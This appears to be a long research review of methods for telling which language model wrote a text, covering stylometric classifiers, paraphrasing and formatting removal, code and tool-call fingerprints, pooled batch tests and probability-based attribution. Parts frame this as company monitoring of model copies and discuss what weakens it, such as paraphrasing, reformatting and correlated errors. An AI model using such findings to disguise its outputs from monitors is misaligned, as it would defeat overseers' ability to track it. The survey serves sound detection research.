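Released models differ in much more than a random seed. Two versions of Llama or Claude may differ in size, training data, post-training and age at once, and a reader may see their text only after somebody has edited it. The study closest to this situation, published by Modarres and colleagues in October 2026, compared models from different companies, models from the same family, small models with the larger models they were distilled from, and copies of one model with different amounts of a single fine-tuning update applied. The researchers also removed cues from many of the texts, one kind at a time, to see how long the models stayed recognisable.

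### Models, prompts and features

The main panel had 19 models from eight families: four Llama models, three Qwen3 models, and two each of Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1. Each model answered the same 799 prompts at a temperature of 1. About half the prompts came from one public collection of open-ended requests and a quarter from another. A language model drafted the remaining quarter, which covered five tasks ranging from creative writing to rewriting a supplied passage, and the researchers reviewed the drafts.

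Modarres and colleagues described each response with four kinds of feature. The layout features were 25 simple counts, including length, headings, list items, commas and repeated phrases. The grammar features covered sequences of parts of speech, variety of vocabulary and the share of function words. The wording features recorded how often a response used particular words, two-word phrases and strings of three to five characters. The fourth was an embedding from an OpenAI model, which mainly represents meaning but also reflects some style.

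Their main classifier was a logistic regression, which scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the features. The researchers trained it on responses to four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on responses to the rest, rotating the split until every response had been tested once. That left about 640 training responses per model, whereas Sun and colleagues had 10,000. A small neural network did about as well, but it was trained on the same small set of responses. A larger classifier with more data would probably score higher on most of these comparisons.

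### Stripping and paraphrasing the text

To make the altered texts, the researchers first cut 15 words from each end of a response (fewer if it was short). Next they removed headings, lists, bold type and other formatting. Finally they lowercased everything and deleted punctuation, symbols and emojis. Below, "stripped" text means text that has gone through all three steps. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase either about a third of a response's sentences or the whole response, and then stripped the paraphrases.

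They tested these versions on one model from each of the eight families, where chance is 12.5%.

| Version of the text | All features | Wording only | Layout only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 81.4% | 80.1% | 52.4% |
| Ends cut | 76.1% | 76.3% | 48.8% |
| Ends cut, no formatting | 71.9% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| Stripped | 67.0% | 67.8% | 25.6% |
| One-third paraphrased | 77.9% | 74.4% | 50.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
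| One-third paraphrased, then stripped | 61.5% | 61.0% | 24.5% |
| Fully paraphrased, then stripped | 55.9% | 53.9% | 23.1% |

Modarres and colleagues almost certainly trained a new classifier for each version of the texts. They don't say so explicitly, but they recomputed the features for every version and fitted the word lists and scaling on the training portion of each split. The 55.9% therefore applies to a classifier trained on hundreds of labelled, paraphrased and stripped examples from each candidate. A classifier trained only on raw text would probably do worse on these texts.

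Full paraphrasing lowered the classifier's score by 9.5 percentage points, and stripping lowered it by 14.4. Together they lowered it by 25.5, slightly more than the sum, so they seem to remove mostly different cues. The wording features accounted for nearly all of the classifier's performance on raw text. On the stripped text, they did slightly better alone than with the other features added. Extra features wouldn't hurt an ideal classifier, so this is a sign that the classifier had too few examples to use them all.

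The paraphraser's instructions also matter. GPT-4o mini had to keep every claim, example and qualification, the tone, the level of formality and the broad organisation, and to stay within about 15% of the original length. These limits help control the experiment, but someone trying to hide the source could also ask for a different tone and layout. The researchers tried only this paraphraser, and it seems to have removed fewer identifying cues in other languages. When the eight models answered in Persian, full paraphrasing lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 79.3%, and in Chinese from 83.6% to 79.5%. GPT-4o mini may rewrite less thoroughly in those languages.

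### Pairs from the same family

For models in the same family, the classifier chose between two candidates, so chance accuracy is 50%. The results below are for raw text, ordered from the hardest pair to tell apart to the easiest.

| Pair | All features | Wording only | Layout only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4% | 59.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | 62.3% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
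| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 64.3% | 60.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, two releases | 66.7% | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 68.0% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 70.5% | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0% | 68.6% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 69.0% | 60.5% |
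| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B | 73.8% | 69.5% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B | 75.0% | 71.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B | 78.4% | 79.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% | 78.7% | 63.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9% | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral Small 3 and Mistral Small 3.2 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 74.3% |

Each figure is based on about 1,600 responses, so the margin of error is roughly 2.5 percentage points. The order of neighbouring rows could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 61% and 94% is far too wide for chance to explain.

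Differences in size explain little of why some pairs are harder to tell apart than others. The two Llama 3.1 models differ almost ninefold in size but were the hardest pair in the table. The two Gemma models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, were among the easiest, although the full name of the 26B model suggests that it uses only about 4 billion parameters for each token.

The Qwen3 results make more sense given how Alibaba trained the models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through four stages of post-training, while the 8B and 14B models were distilled from the 32B model or an even larger one. The two distilled models are hard to tell apart (62.3%), and each is easier to tell from the 32B model (73.8% and 75.0%). Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning two models on the same dialogues made them sound alike, and distilling two models by the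 same method might have a similar effect. It is a little surprising that they didn't also end up closer to the 32B model, whose probabilities they may have learned to match.

Later training can matter more than size. Llama 3.1 70B was easier to tell from Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, than from the 8B model released alongside it, though only by five points. The DeepSeek pair is a cleaner comparison because the newer version has the same structure and size as the preview, but DeepSeek retrained it, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4 Flash API into public beta* (2026). *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the change as a new round of fine-tuning. That alone was enough to tell the two versions apart with 66.7% accuracy. Styles also seem to drift across the whole industry. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports a consistent shift from a formal, noun-heavy style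 in 2024 models to more direct and argumentative prose in 2026 models.

The Mistral result may have a similar cause. Mistral AI said in *Mistral Small 3* that it used neither reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) nor synthetic data for that model. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral just updated its open source Small model from 3.1 to 3.2*, Small 3.2 builds on an intermediate release, 3.1, and is meant to follow instructions better and repeat itself less. Neither source confirms that Mistral had added synthetic data or reinforcement learning by Small 3.2, but if it had, the two models would have learned their manner of answering from quite different material.

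No single rule explains all the results in the table. GPT-4.1 and its mini version share a version number but still gave 79.4%, well above any Llama pair. The families come from different developers, who differ in how they make a smaller or newer model and may also put different software or hidden instructions around each one. Modarres and colleagues note that when a model runs behind a company's interface, part of its fingerprint may come from that surrounding system.

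All 15 tests were also easier than the task a real reader might face, because the classifier only had to choose between two given models. If the list had included all 19, there would have been many more wrong answers to choose from, and the classifier could not have correctly identified a model that was not on the list.

### Llama pairs after treatment

The researchers published results for every treatment on the six Llama pairs, using all features and a chance level of 50%.

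| Pair | Raw | Stripped | Paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 8B and 3.1 70B | 62.1% | 57.1% | 55.8% | 54.7% |
| 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B | 63.8% | 58.9% | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | 65.5% | 58.1% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| 3.3 70B and 4 Maverick | 66.0% | 63.8% | 61.3% | 56.5% |
| 3.1 8B and 4 Maverick | 68.2% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| 3.1 70B and 4 Maverick | 70.7% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 59.9% |

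(The raw figures differ by up to 2.8 points from those in the main results, and Modarres and colleagues don't explain why.)

After full paraphrasing and stripping, accuracy was between 54.7% and 59.9%. Even the lowest figure is more than three standard errors above 50%, so the texts probably still carried some information about which model wrote them, but not much. A reader who is right 55% of the time makes 45 mistakes in every hundred texts, compared with 50 by guessing.

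The treatments also removed a larger share of the signal for the Llama pairs than for the models from different companies that Sun and colleagues tested. For the different companies' models, accuracy fell from about 69 points above chance to 43, so nearly two-thirds of the advantage remained. The Llama pairs kept between a third and a half of theirs. The comparison is rough, since one test had eight candidates and the others had two, but it suggests that closely related models have fewer differences left to identify them once these cues are removed.

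Other families may not behave like Llama. The Claude and Mistral Small pairs started from much higher accuracies, and Modarres and colleagues give only raw-text results for them.

### Teachers and students

In all three pairs in the study, the distilled model (the "student") was fairly easy to tell apart from the larger model it learned from (the "teacher"), even though one might expect them to sound alike.

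| Teacher and student | Raw | Stripped | Paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.3% | 71.3% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 76.9% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 62.8% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.7% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 83.1% |

The Mistral pair was easier to tell apart than any pair from a single family, and accuracy on it was still 83.1% after both treatments. The way Nvidia made the student may help explain this. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, started from the base versions of Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 and removed the parts of each network that mattered least on sample texts. They then trained the smaller network to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. They lacked the teachers' original training data, so they used their own dataset and first fine-tuned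 the teachers on about 100 billion tokens of it. Finally, they instruction-tuned the smaller network with their own recipe.

Anyone who compares the finished chat models is therefore comparing two companies' post-training, and the teacher in that comparison isn't quite the model used to train the student. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Sreenivas and colleagues used the same instruction-tuning recipe for the Llama student, which was much harder to tell from its teacher.

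Once a text has lost its formatting, line breaks and punctuation, the layout features can record little besides length and repetition. They still separated the stripped Mistral texts with 98.4% accuracy, so one of the two models must have written much longer or more repetitive responses than the other. After GPT-4o mini had paraphrased the texts in full, the layout features reached only 73.1%, so paraphrasing apparently removed much of this difference. A base model often rambles or repeats itself when given a chat prompt, and Nvidia released a base version of the student. Modarres and colleagues identify the teacher as the "Instruct" version but don't specify which version of the student they used. If it was the base version, 99.7% would be unsurprising. Length and repetition can't explain everything, however, since the wording features alone reached 81.8% after both stripping and paraphrasing.

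According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind trained the 27B Gemma model on 13 trillion tokens using ordinary next-token prediction, and trained the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens to match a larger model's probabilities. The larger model also generated most of the example answers used in post-training.

Modarres and colleagues conclude that distillation can leave a strong signature of its own. However, the models in each pair also differ in size, and those in at least the Nvidia pairs differ in training data and probably in post-training, so the experiment doesn't isolate distillation as the cause. It still adds three examples of models that share a lineage but are easy to tell apart.

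### One fine-tuning update, applied in steps

To compare models that differ by a known amount, the researchers fine-tuned two models themselves, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a compact update ΔW to add to them. The update can be added at any strength α:

W = W₀ + α ΔW

The value α sets how much of a fine-tuning update is applied to a model. An α of 0 gives the original model, 0.2 moves it a fifth of the way to the fine-tuned one, and 1 gives the fully fine-tuned model. The researchers made two updates for each model, one from 1,200 school-level maths problems and one from 1,200 competition problems. They then generated responses to the 799 prompts at eight values of α: 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

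Logistic regression was used to distinguish each strength from the original model and from the strength just below it. These are the averages over all strengths and both sets of problems, using the wording features (chance is 50%).

| | Against the original | Against the previous strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.5% | 56.5% |

The other features gave similar results. Accuracy in telling the updated model from the original rose as the update grew stronger, while accuracy in telling neighbouring versions of Llama apart stayed close to chance at most strengths. Some neighbouring versions of Qwen in the middle of the strength range were easier to tell apart.

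Versions can be nearly impossible to tell from their neighbours yet fairly easy to tell from the original, because small differences add up. Total variation distance determines the highest accuracy any reader can achieve, and the distance from the first version to the last can't exceed the sum of the steps between them. For Llama, an average accuracy of 60.2% means that at least one strength lay a distance of 0.2 or more from the original. Spread over seven steps, that requires an average of only about 0.03 per step, which would let a perfect reader choose correctly between neighbours 51.5% of the time. A single test with 1,600 responses could not distinguish that accuracy from chance.

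A company that updates a model slightly every week could therefore be unable to tell each version from the previous one, even though the first and last versions of the year were clearly different. Unlike the scaled LoRA update, real updates don't all change the model in the same direction, so the differences might accumulate more slowly or partly cancel out.

The updates trained the models only on maths problems, but they also changed how the models answered the test prompts, which were mostly open-ended requests. Fine-tuning a model for one narrow job may therefore alter its fingerprint on unrelated tasks too.

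### How much text, and what kind

All these accuracies are for single responses, and shorter texts contain less information. Modarres and colleagues gave the classifier parts of the paraphrased and stripped responses from the eight families, using only responses of at least 400 words. The classifier identified the right model about 22% of the time from 50 words at the beginning or middle, about 27% from 50 words at the end, and about 50% from the full response, where chance is 12.5%. Pooling several texts from one source also provides more evidence.

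At every length limit, the end of the response was more informative than the beginning or middle. Sun and colleagues had found the opening especially revealing, but only in unaltered text. Paraphrasing can replace a telltale first word, and stripping removes it. The way a response ends, such as with a summary or a list of next steps, probably survives both better.

The type of task made an even larger difference. The researchers trained the classifier on three of the four prompt sets and tested it on the five tasks they had designed, again with eight candidates and raw text. It identified the right model for 95.3% of responses that argued a case or gave advice, 87.8% of creative writing and 84.7% of explanations. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the models had to rewrite a supplied passage, and to 39.4% when they had to combine four supplied notes into one text.

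A likely reason for the drop is that a model rewriting a passage has little freedom over what to mention, in what order or at what length. The unfamiliar prompts can't explain it, because they were just as new for the tasks with high scores. Testing on a prompt set that the classifier hadn't seen generally lowered scores on raw text by only about six points. When models are given no task at all, they differ even in the subjects they choose. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Llama models often turned to fantasy when they wrote about literature, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models wrote almost no fantasy.

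Much of the text that passes between copies of a model inside a company presumably resembles the constrained tasks, since one copy may be summarising files or revising another's draft, so the 95.3% accuracy on advice is probably a poor guide to how recognisable such messages are. However, each task had only 40 prompts, and results varied widely between models. The classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's combined notes and 36 of Llama 4 Maverick's. Those two models accounted for about 60% of its correct answers on that task, while three of the other six were recognised at or barely above the chance rate. Claude's perfect score may be partly an artefact, because a classifier that labelled most doubtful texts "Claude" would also label all of Claude's own texts correctly.

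Even on the constrained tasks, the models differed more than these figures suggest. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' responses to a prompt and subtracted that average from each one. This removes what the responses have in common, mostly the subject and the supplied material. Accuracy then rose to 48.8% for rewriting and 53.1% for combining notes. They treat this as a diagnostic tool because a reader with a single text can't compute the average. But a company with the original prompt and access to all the candidate models could generate the comparison texts itself.

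## Evidence from code, tool use and many texts together

Most of the accuracies so far are for classifiers that read one piece of prose. A monitor inside a company will usually have more evidence. Much of what models now do is write code and operate software, which reveals other habits, and a monitor can often collect hundreds of outputs from one source before making a decision.

### Code

In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) tried to tell C programs written by GPT-4.1 from those written by GPT-4o, two OpenAI models released about a year apart. Their best classifier, built from a network pretrained on code, picked the right model for 97.6% of the test programs (chance is 50%). It did about as well, at 95.4%, when choosing among five models from five companies.

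The researchers wrote 300 task templates with blanks, such as a request to sort an array of a certain size by a named method. They filled the blanks in different ways to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models wrote a program for each task, and the researchers discarded exact duplicates and programs that wouldn't compile. They trained the classifiers on 80% of the remaining programs and tested them on the rest.

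The closest comparison in prose is between GPT-4.1 and its mini version, which Modarres and colleagues told apart with 79.4% accuracy. Much of the gap between this and the result on code may come from the method. Bisztray and colleagues used a far more powerful classifier and 3,200 training programs per model, five times as many texts as Modarres and colleagues used. Bisztray and colleagues also tried a linear classifier, more like the one Modarres and colleagues used, and it scored 86.4%.

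The test design may also have helped the classifier. Each model answered each template about 13 times, and Bisztray and colleagues deliberately kept near-copies that differed only in details such as variable names. They don't say whether they kept all of a template's programs together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they split at random, the classifier had almost always seen the same model solve the same task with slightly different numbers, and could have memorised, for example, how GPT-4.1 writes a bubble sort. Modarres and colleagues tested only on prompts the classifier hadn't seen. Bisztray and colleagues did run a check on new prompts, where the classifier named the right model with 99% and 100% confidence, but they don't report how many programs they checked.

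Still, code probably carries more evidence than prose of the same length. A programming task fixes what the program must do but leaves the variable names, comments, spacing and printed messages to the author, who makes such choices on nearly every line. Comments were a strong cue: given the task of printing a single message, GPT-4o explained two of its lines in comments and GPT-4.1 explained none. Yet removing all comments typically lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only two to three points, so other habits must also distinguish the models. These seem to be mostly surface habits, since measures of program structure, such as how deeply loops are nested, changed accuracy by no more than about 0.4 points.

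A tool that reformats code and renames variables might therefore remove much of the signal, but Bisztray and colleagues didn't test any attempt to disguise the code. They also tested only C code written by models on the candidate list.

### Tool calls and tokenizers

An agent (a model that acts through software tools) must write its requests in a strict format. A program called a parser rejects any request that breaks this format, and the agent then receives an error message and tries again. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) used these failures to identify the model behind an agent.

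The researchers first searched for strings that some models copy badly, such as an identifier with an invisible character in the middle. They told the agent to pass each string to a tool unchanged, then recorded the first outcome and every repair the agent attempted, such as cutting the string short or adding a missing escape code. They had estimated from practice runs how often each of six candidate models follows one kind of repair with another. They could then calculate how probable the agent's repairs would be under each candidate, combine the evidence from 50 strings and choose the best match.

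| Evidence used | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.8% |
| First outcome and repairs | 93.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The first outcome depends heavily on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and the two models in each pair share one. The 66.8% is almost exactly the score from always recognising the family and guessing at random between its members. The models behaved differently only after the error. Llama 3 70B more often added the missing escape code, while the 8B model tended to shorten the string, trigger a new error and get stuck. The order of the repairs also mattered. A version of the test that only counted the repairs reached 77.0% on all six models.

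This looks like a difference in ability as much as in style. One model in each pair is about nine or ten times the size of the other, and two models of similar ability might well repair their mistakes in similar ways.

Zhao and colleagues chose their strings to provoke revealing errors, so a monitor that only reads ordinary logs would see fewer and less informative errors. Even with the chosen strings, accuracy was 65.2% with one string and 92.8% with ten. The 96.0% figure comes from repeated trials on the same 50 test strings, so it is weak evidence of how well other strings would work. The method also needs informative error messages, and software that cleans up strings before they reach the tool would suppress many of the errors.

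Many services report how many tokens a prompt contained, and two models with the same tokenizer should give the same counts, apart from a constant difference if one has longer hidden instructions. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether matching counts identify models from the same family. A score based on 30 texts correctly separated all 12 pairs used to set its threshold into same-family and different-family pairs. Rate limits and missing counts left only six of 12 new pairs usable. The score got both different-family pairs right but missed two of the four same-family pairs, a Qwen 3.8 pair and a DeepSeek V4 pair.

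Those misses show that models in the same family can have different counts. Chen also warns that matching counts indicate a shared tokenizer and a shared way of wrapping requests, not that one model descends from the other. The warning is based on what the counts measure rather than on an observed false match. It seems right, because a developer can use a published tokenizer for a model trained from scratch. An intermediary could also rewrite the counts.

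### What pooling can do

A weak classifier becomes much more useful when it is applied to many texts from the same source. Suppose it picks the correct one of two related models 55% of the time, roughly what Modarres and colleagues found for the hardest Llama pairs after paraphrasing and stripping. A monitor runs it on 100 texts that all came from one of the two models and takes the majority answer.

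Out of 100 answers, an average of 55 will be right and 45 wrong. The standard deviation of the number of right answers is about 5, so the majority is correct about 84% of the time if ties are settled by a coin toss. With 500 texts, the average is 275 right answers and the standard deviation is only about 11, so the majority is correct about 99% of the time. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of texts, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

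The number of texts needed rises steeply as the models become more similar. A classifier that is right 51.5% of the time on single texts, the average for neighbouring versions of the fine-tuned Llama model, would need about 6,000 texts to reach 99% accuracy. For identical instances, accuracy stays at 50% however many texts are used.

All of this assumes that the texts share one source. A monitor can often establish that without identifying the source, for example when every text came through the same account. If the texts come from different sources, the vote can at best identify the most common one.

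It also assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, and they often won't be. Texts on one subject may mislead it in the same way. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, then n texts are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 500 texts count as about 83, and the majority is correct roughly 82% of the time instead of 99%. However many texts the monitor adds, they never count for more than 100.

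Pooling texts can even lower accuracy when a classifier makes many more errors on one model than on the other. A classifier that recognises 80% of one model's texts and 30% of the other's is right 55% of the time on an equal mixture. If it labelled large batches from a single model by majority vote, it would be almost always right about the first model and almost always wrong about the second, for an average accuracy of about 50%.

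### Conversations with different hidden instructions

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) provides a real case in which pooling helped but many errors didn't cancel. The researchers built a classifier to judge whether two conversations came from chatbots with the same system prompt, the hidden instructions for how a model should behave. A separate model held ordinary conversations with the chatbots on 70 topics, mostly customer service and negotiation. The researchers trained the classifier on pairs of conversations involving 15 system prompts and tested it on five new ones.

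Both chatbots in a test pair ran the same model and discussed the same topic, so the only systematic difference was in their instructions, which set a manner such as concise or warm. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50. Different instructions alone can therefore make two instances of one model easy to tell apart.

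A simple majority vote improved much less. Its accuracy, averaged over matching and non-matching cases, rose from 68% with one pair to 79% with 20 and was still 79% with 50. With 50 pairs, the vote correctly identified 99% of the matches, up from 75% with one pair, but it also gave a false match in about 40% of the cases where the instructions differed, no fewer than with one pair. If the errors had been independent, 50 votes would have cut that to well under 10%, so some different sets of instructions evidently produced similar conversations nearly every time. Requiring 36 of the 50 votes reduced the false matches to 7% but also missed about a quarter of the true ones.

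Splitting one long conversation into pieces helped even less, and is a poor substitute for collecting separate conversations. White and colleagues cut 24-turn conversations into overlapping three-turn pieces. A vote over all the later pieces gave an AUC of 0.88, the same as the opening piece alone.

The same researchers also trained a classifier to identify the underlying model. It separated GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B, two open models from OpenAI, with 95% accuracy. Each conversation contained about five chatbot replies, so the classifier had more text to use than a single answer would provide. They trained it on about 1,000 conversations for each combination of model and instructions, and the same limited set of topics recurred throughout, so a monitor might not reach 95% on unfamiliar topics.

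### Testing a whole batch at once

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether two batches of texts could have come from the same distribution, so a monitor doesn't have to classify each text and count votes. The test needs only samples from a reference model and from the unknown source, not labelled examples of the suspect model.

The test first measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then averages this similarity within the reference batch, within the unknown batch, and between the two:

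difference = within reference + within unknown − 2 × between

If both batches have the same source, answers should be about as similar across batches as within them, so the difference should be close to zero. The researchers repeatedly compared pairs of batches from the reference model to find out how large this difference can get by chance. They set the threshold so that about 5% of such comparisons would raise a false alarm.

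With 25 prompts and an average of ten short answers to each, the test caught substitutions between unrelated models in every trial. Within the Llama family, the detection rate ranged from 53% to 100%. It was lowest for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, at 53% or 75% depending on which was the reference. All the reference models were Llama or Mistral models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch a swap within another family.

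That is less than the voting example would suggest. Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right about 61% of the time on single responses from the same Llama pair, and the majority of 250 independent votes at that accuracy would almost never be wrong. But their classifier was trained on labelled examples from both models and used much longer texts. Gao and colleagues' test needs no advance information about the alternative, so it can detect a change that nobody anticipated, but it compares characters position by position, which is a crude measure of style.

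Larger batches recover much of the lost sensitivity. Gao and colleagues tried the test on a version of Llama 3 8B whose weights had been rounded to 8-bit numbers to save memory. The test detected the change in 30% of trials with 250 answers and in 96% with 1,250. Pooling texts also reveals differences in sampling settings, which Sun and colleagues' classifier could barely detect in single texts. The batch test distinguished a temperature of 1 from 0.5 or 1.5 in at least 97% of trials.

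The test also detected small amounts of training. It detected the change in Llama 3 8B more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, which adjusted the weights 42 times. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, which fits Modarres and colleagues' finding that training on maths problems changes how a model answers unrelated requests.

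Gao and colleagues then applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged the outputs of 11 as differing from those of the weights Meta had published. Two copies sold under the same name may therefore differ. A provider may have rounded the weights, changed the settings or altered the model in some other way, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

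Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that some outputs differed from those of the official versions. It warns that a pass doesn't prove that a reseller is serving the real model, because the test compares only the sampled outputs. A reseller could pass on one kind of question and fail on another.

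### Using the models' own probabilities

A company that can run the candidate models has a more direct way to combine evidence. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, measure how surprising each token is under a candidate model, given all the tokens before it. They compare the average surprise with the average expected under that model at the same points in the text. As the text gets longer, the two averages should converge if the candidate wrote it, but a gap should remain if a sufficiently different source did.

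They prove that the probability of either kind of error, a false attribution or a miss, falls exponentially with the length of the text. The proof doesn't treat tokens as independent, which would be plainly wrong for language, because it compares each token with what the model expected at that exact point. They also show that, for some pairs of models, no test can do better than exponential. In their simplified case, where each token really is independent, the two error probabilities must add up to at least

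½ e^(−N·D)

N is the number of tokens, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models' token probabilities differ. Halving D doubles the amount of text needed to reach the same bound. The test can tell closely related models apart as long as D is above zero, but it can need far more text than a monitor has.

In practice, 300 tokens were usually enough to tell the models apart. The researchers had Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Qwen 32B continue the openings of news articles and Wikipedia passages, then tested each model in turn against the other three. The rate of false attributions never exceeded 2%. The test missed none of Llama 2's or Qwen's texts and at most 4% of Falcon's, but it missed 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts.

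Radvand and colleagues explain this by the similarity between the two Llama models. That is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. The test wrongly attributed as many news texts to Falcon as to Llama 2, and the only texts it ever missed were Llama 3's. Some of Llama 3's texts were therefore probably mistaken for those of Falcon, which comes from a different developer.

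## What paraphrasing and deliberate disguise do to attribution

Another program may reword a model's output before it reaches a reader, sometimes to hide its source. Sun et al. and Modarres et al. could still identify many models from paraphrased text, but an older experiment seemed to show that a single paraphrase ruins attribution.

Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, asked whether a text keeps its author when a machine rewrites it several times. The title refers to the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. The seven candidate authors were human writers, counted as one, and six language models of the time, including ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA-65B. Each model continued the first 30 words of human texts from seven collections, such as news articles, scientific abstracts and restaurant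 reviews.

The researchers trained classifiers on half of these texts. They put the other half through a paraphraser three times, each time rewriting the previous version. Two of the four paraphrasers were ChatGPT and PaLM 2 themselves. The other two, Dipper and Pegasus, were models built for paraphrasing. The best classifier on the original texts, a fine-tuned version of BERT, had an F1 score of 0.77 before any rewriting. These are its scores afterwards:

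| Paraphraser | One rewrite | Two rewrites | Three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Dipper | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Pegasus | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Random guessing among seven equally common authors would score about 0.14. ChatGPT's first paraphrase lowered the score by 0.44, and the next two together lowered it by only 0.04.

### The paraphraser's own style

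After a ChatGPT paraphrase, the classifier mostly attributed the texts to ChatGPT, and when it erred after a PaLM 2 paraphrase, it mostly chose PaLM 2. Tripto and colleagues then scored the same classifier with the paraphraser counted as the correct answer. On news articles, one ChatGPT rewrite lowered its F1 score only from 0.72 to 0.65 under this scoring, compared with a drop to 0.26 when the original author was the correct answer.

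A model that paraphrases has to choose words for every sentence, and it seems to choose them much as it does when writing from scratch. This would also explain why the later rewrites had so little effect, since by the second round ChatGPT was paraphrasing text already in its own style.

After Dipper or Pegasus had rewritten the texts, the errors were spread more evenly over the candidates. These paraphrasers may still have their own styles. Neither was on the candidate list, so the classifier could not have attributed any text to them.

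*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found a related effect with a different kind of method, which uses a network's internal representations. The method became less accurate when Dipper had paraphrased the human texts as well as the machine-written ones. The paper suggests that machine paraphrasing can act as spoofing, making the method attribute text to the wrong source.

A model is probably harder to identify from its paraphrases than from text it writes freely. Modarres and colleagues' classifier did far worse on rewrites of a supplied passage than on advice or stories. ChatGPT may have stood out in the 2023 experiment partly because several of the other candidates had little or no training as assistants. It would be harder to pick out among today's assistants.

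### Who counts as the author

Whether the classifier was wrong to name ChatGPT depends on who counts as a paraphrase's author. Researchers who study attacks on detectors usually choose the original source, so they treat naming the paraphraser as an error. Others build collections of machine-generated text by having models paraphrase human articles, and so treat the paraphraser as the author.

Tripto and colleagues argue that who counts as the author after paraphrasing should depend on the purpose. In a plagiarism or copyright case, the ideas matter most, so the original author should keep the credit. In detecting machine-written text, the wording matters most, so a thorough paraphrase makes the paraphraser the author.

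It may be better still to ask separately who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose, as Desai and colleagues did. They gave detectors documents in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, rewritten or polished the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a person 99.3% of the time and recognised the prose as a machine's 81.2% of the time. The second figure may be lower partly because the researchers counted any text that had passed through a model as machine prose, even if the model had barely changed it. The test only separated people from machines, and it would presumably be harder to tell which of two models had supplied the ideas.

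The same distinction applies to monitoring. If the goal is to identify the model that decided what a report would say, attributing the report to the paraphraser is wrong, even if the paraphraser wrote every word.

### Training on originals or on paraphrases

Sun and colleagues reported 91.4% accuracy after paraphrasing, and Tripto and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.33, but these results measure different things. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on paraphrases labelled with the model that wrote the original text. Tripto and colleagues trained theirs only on original texts, so the paraphrases were unlike its training data.

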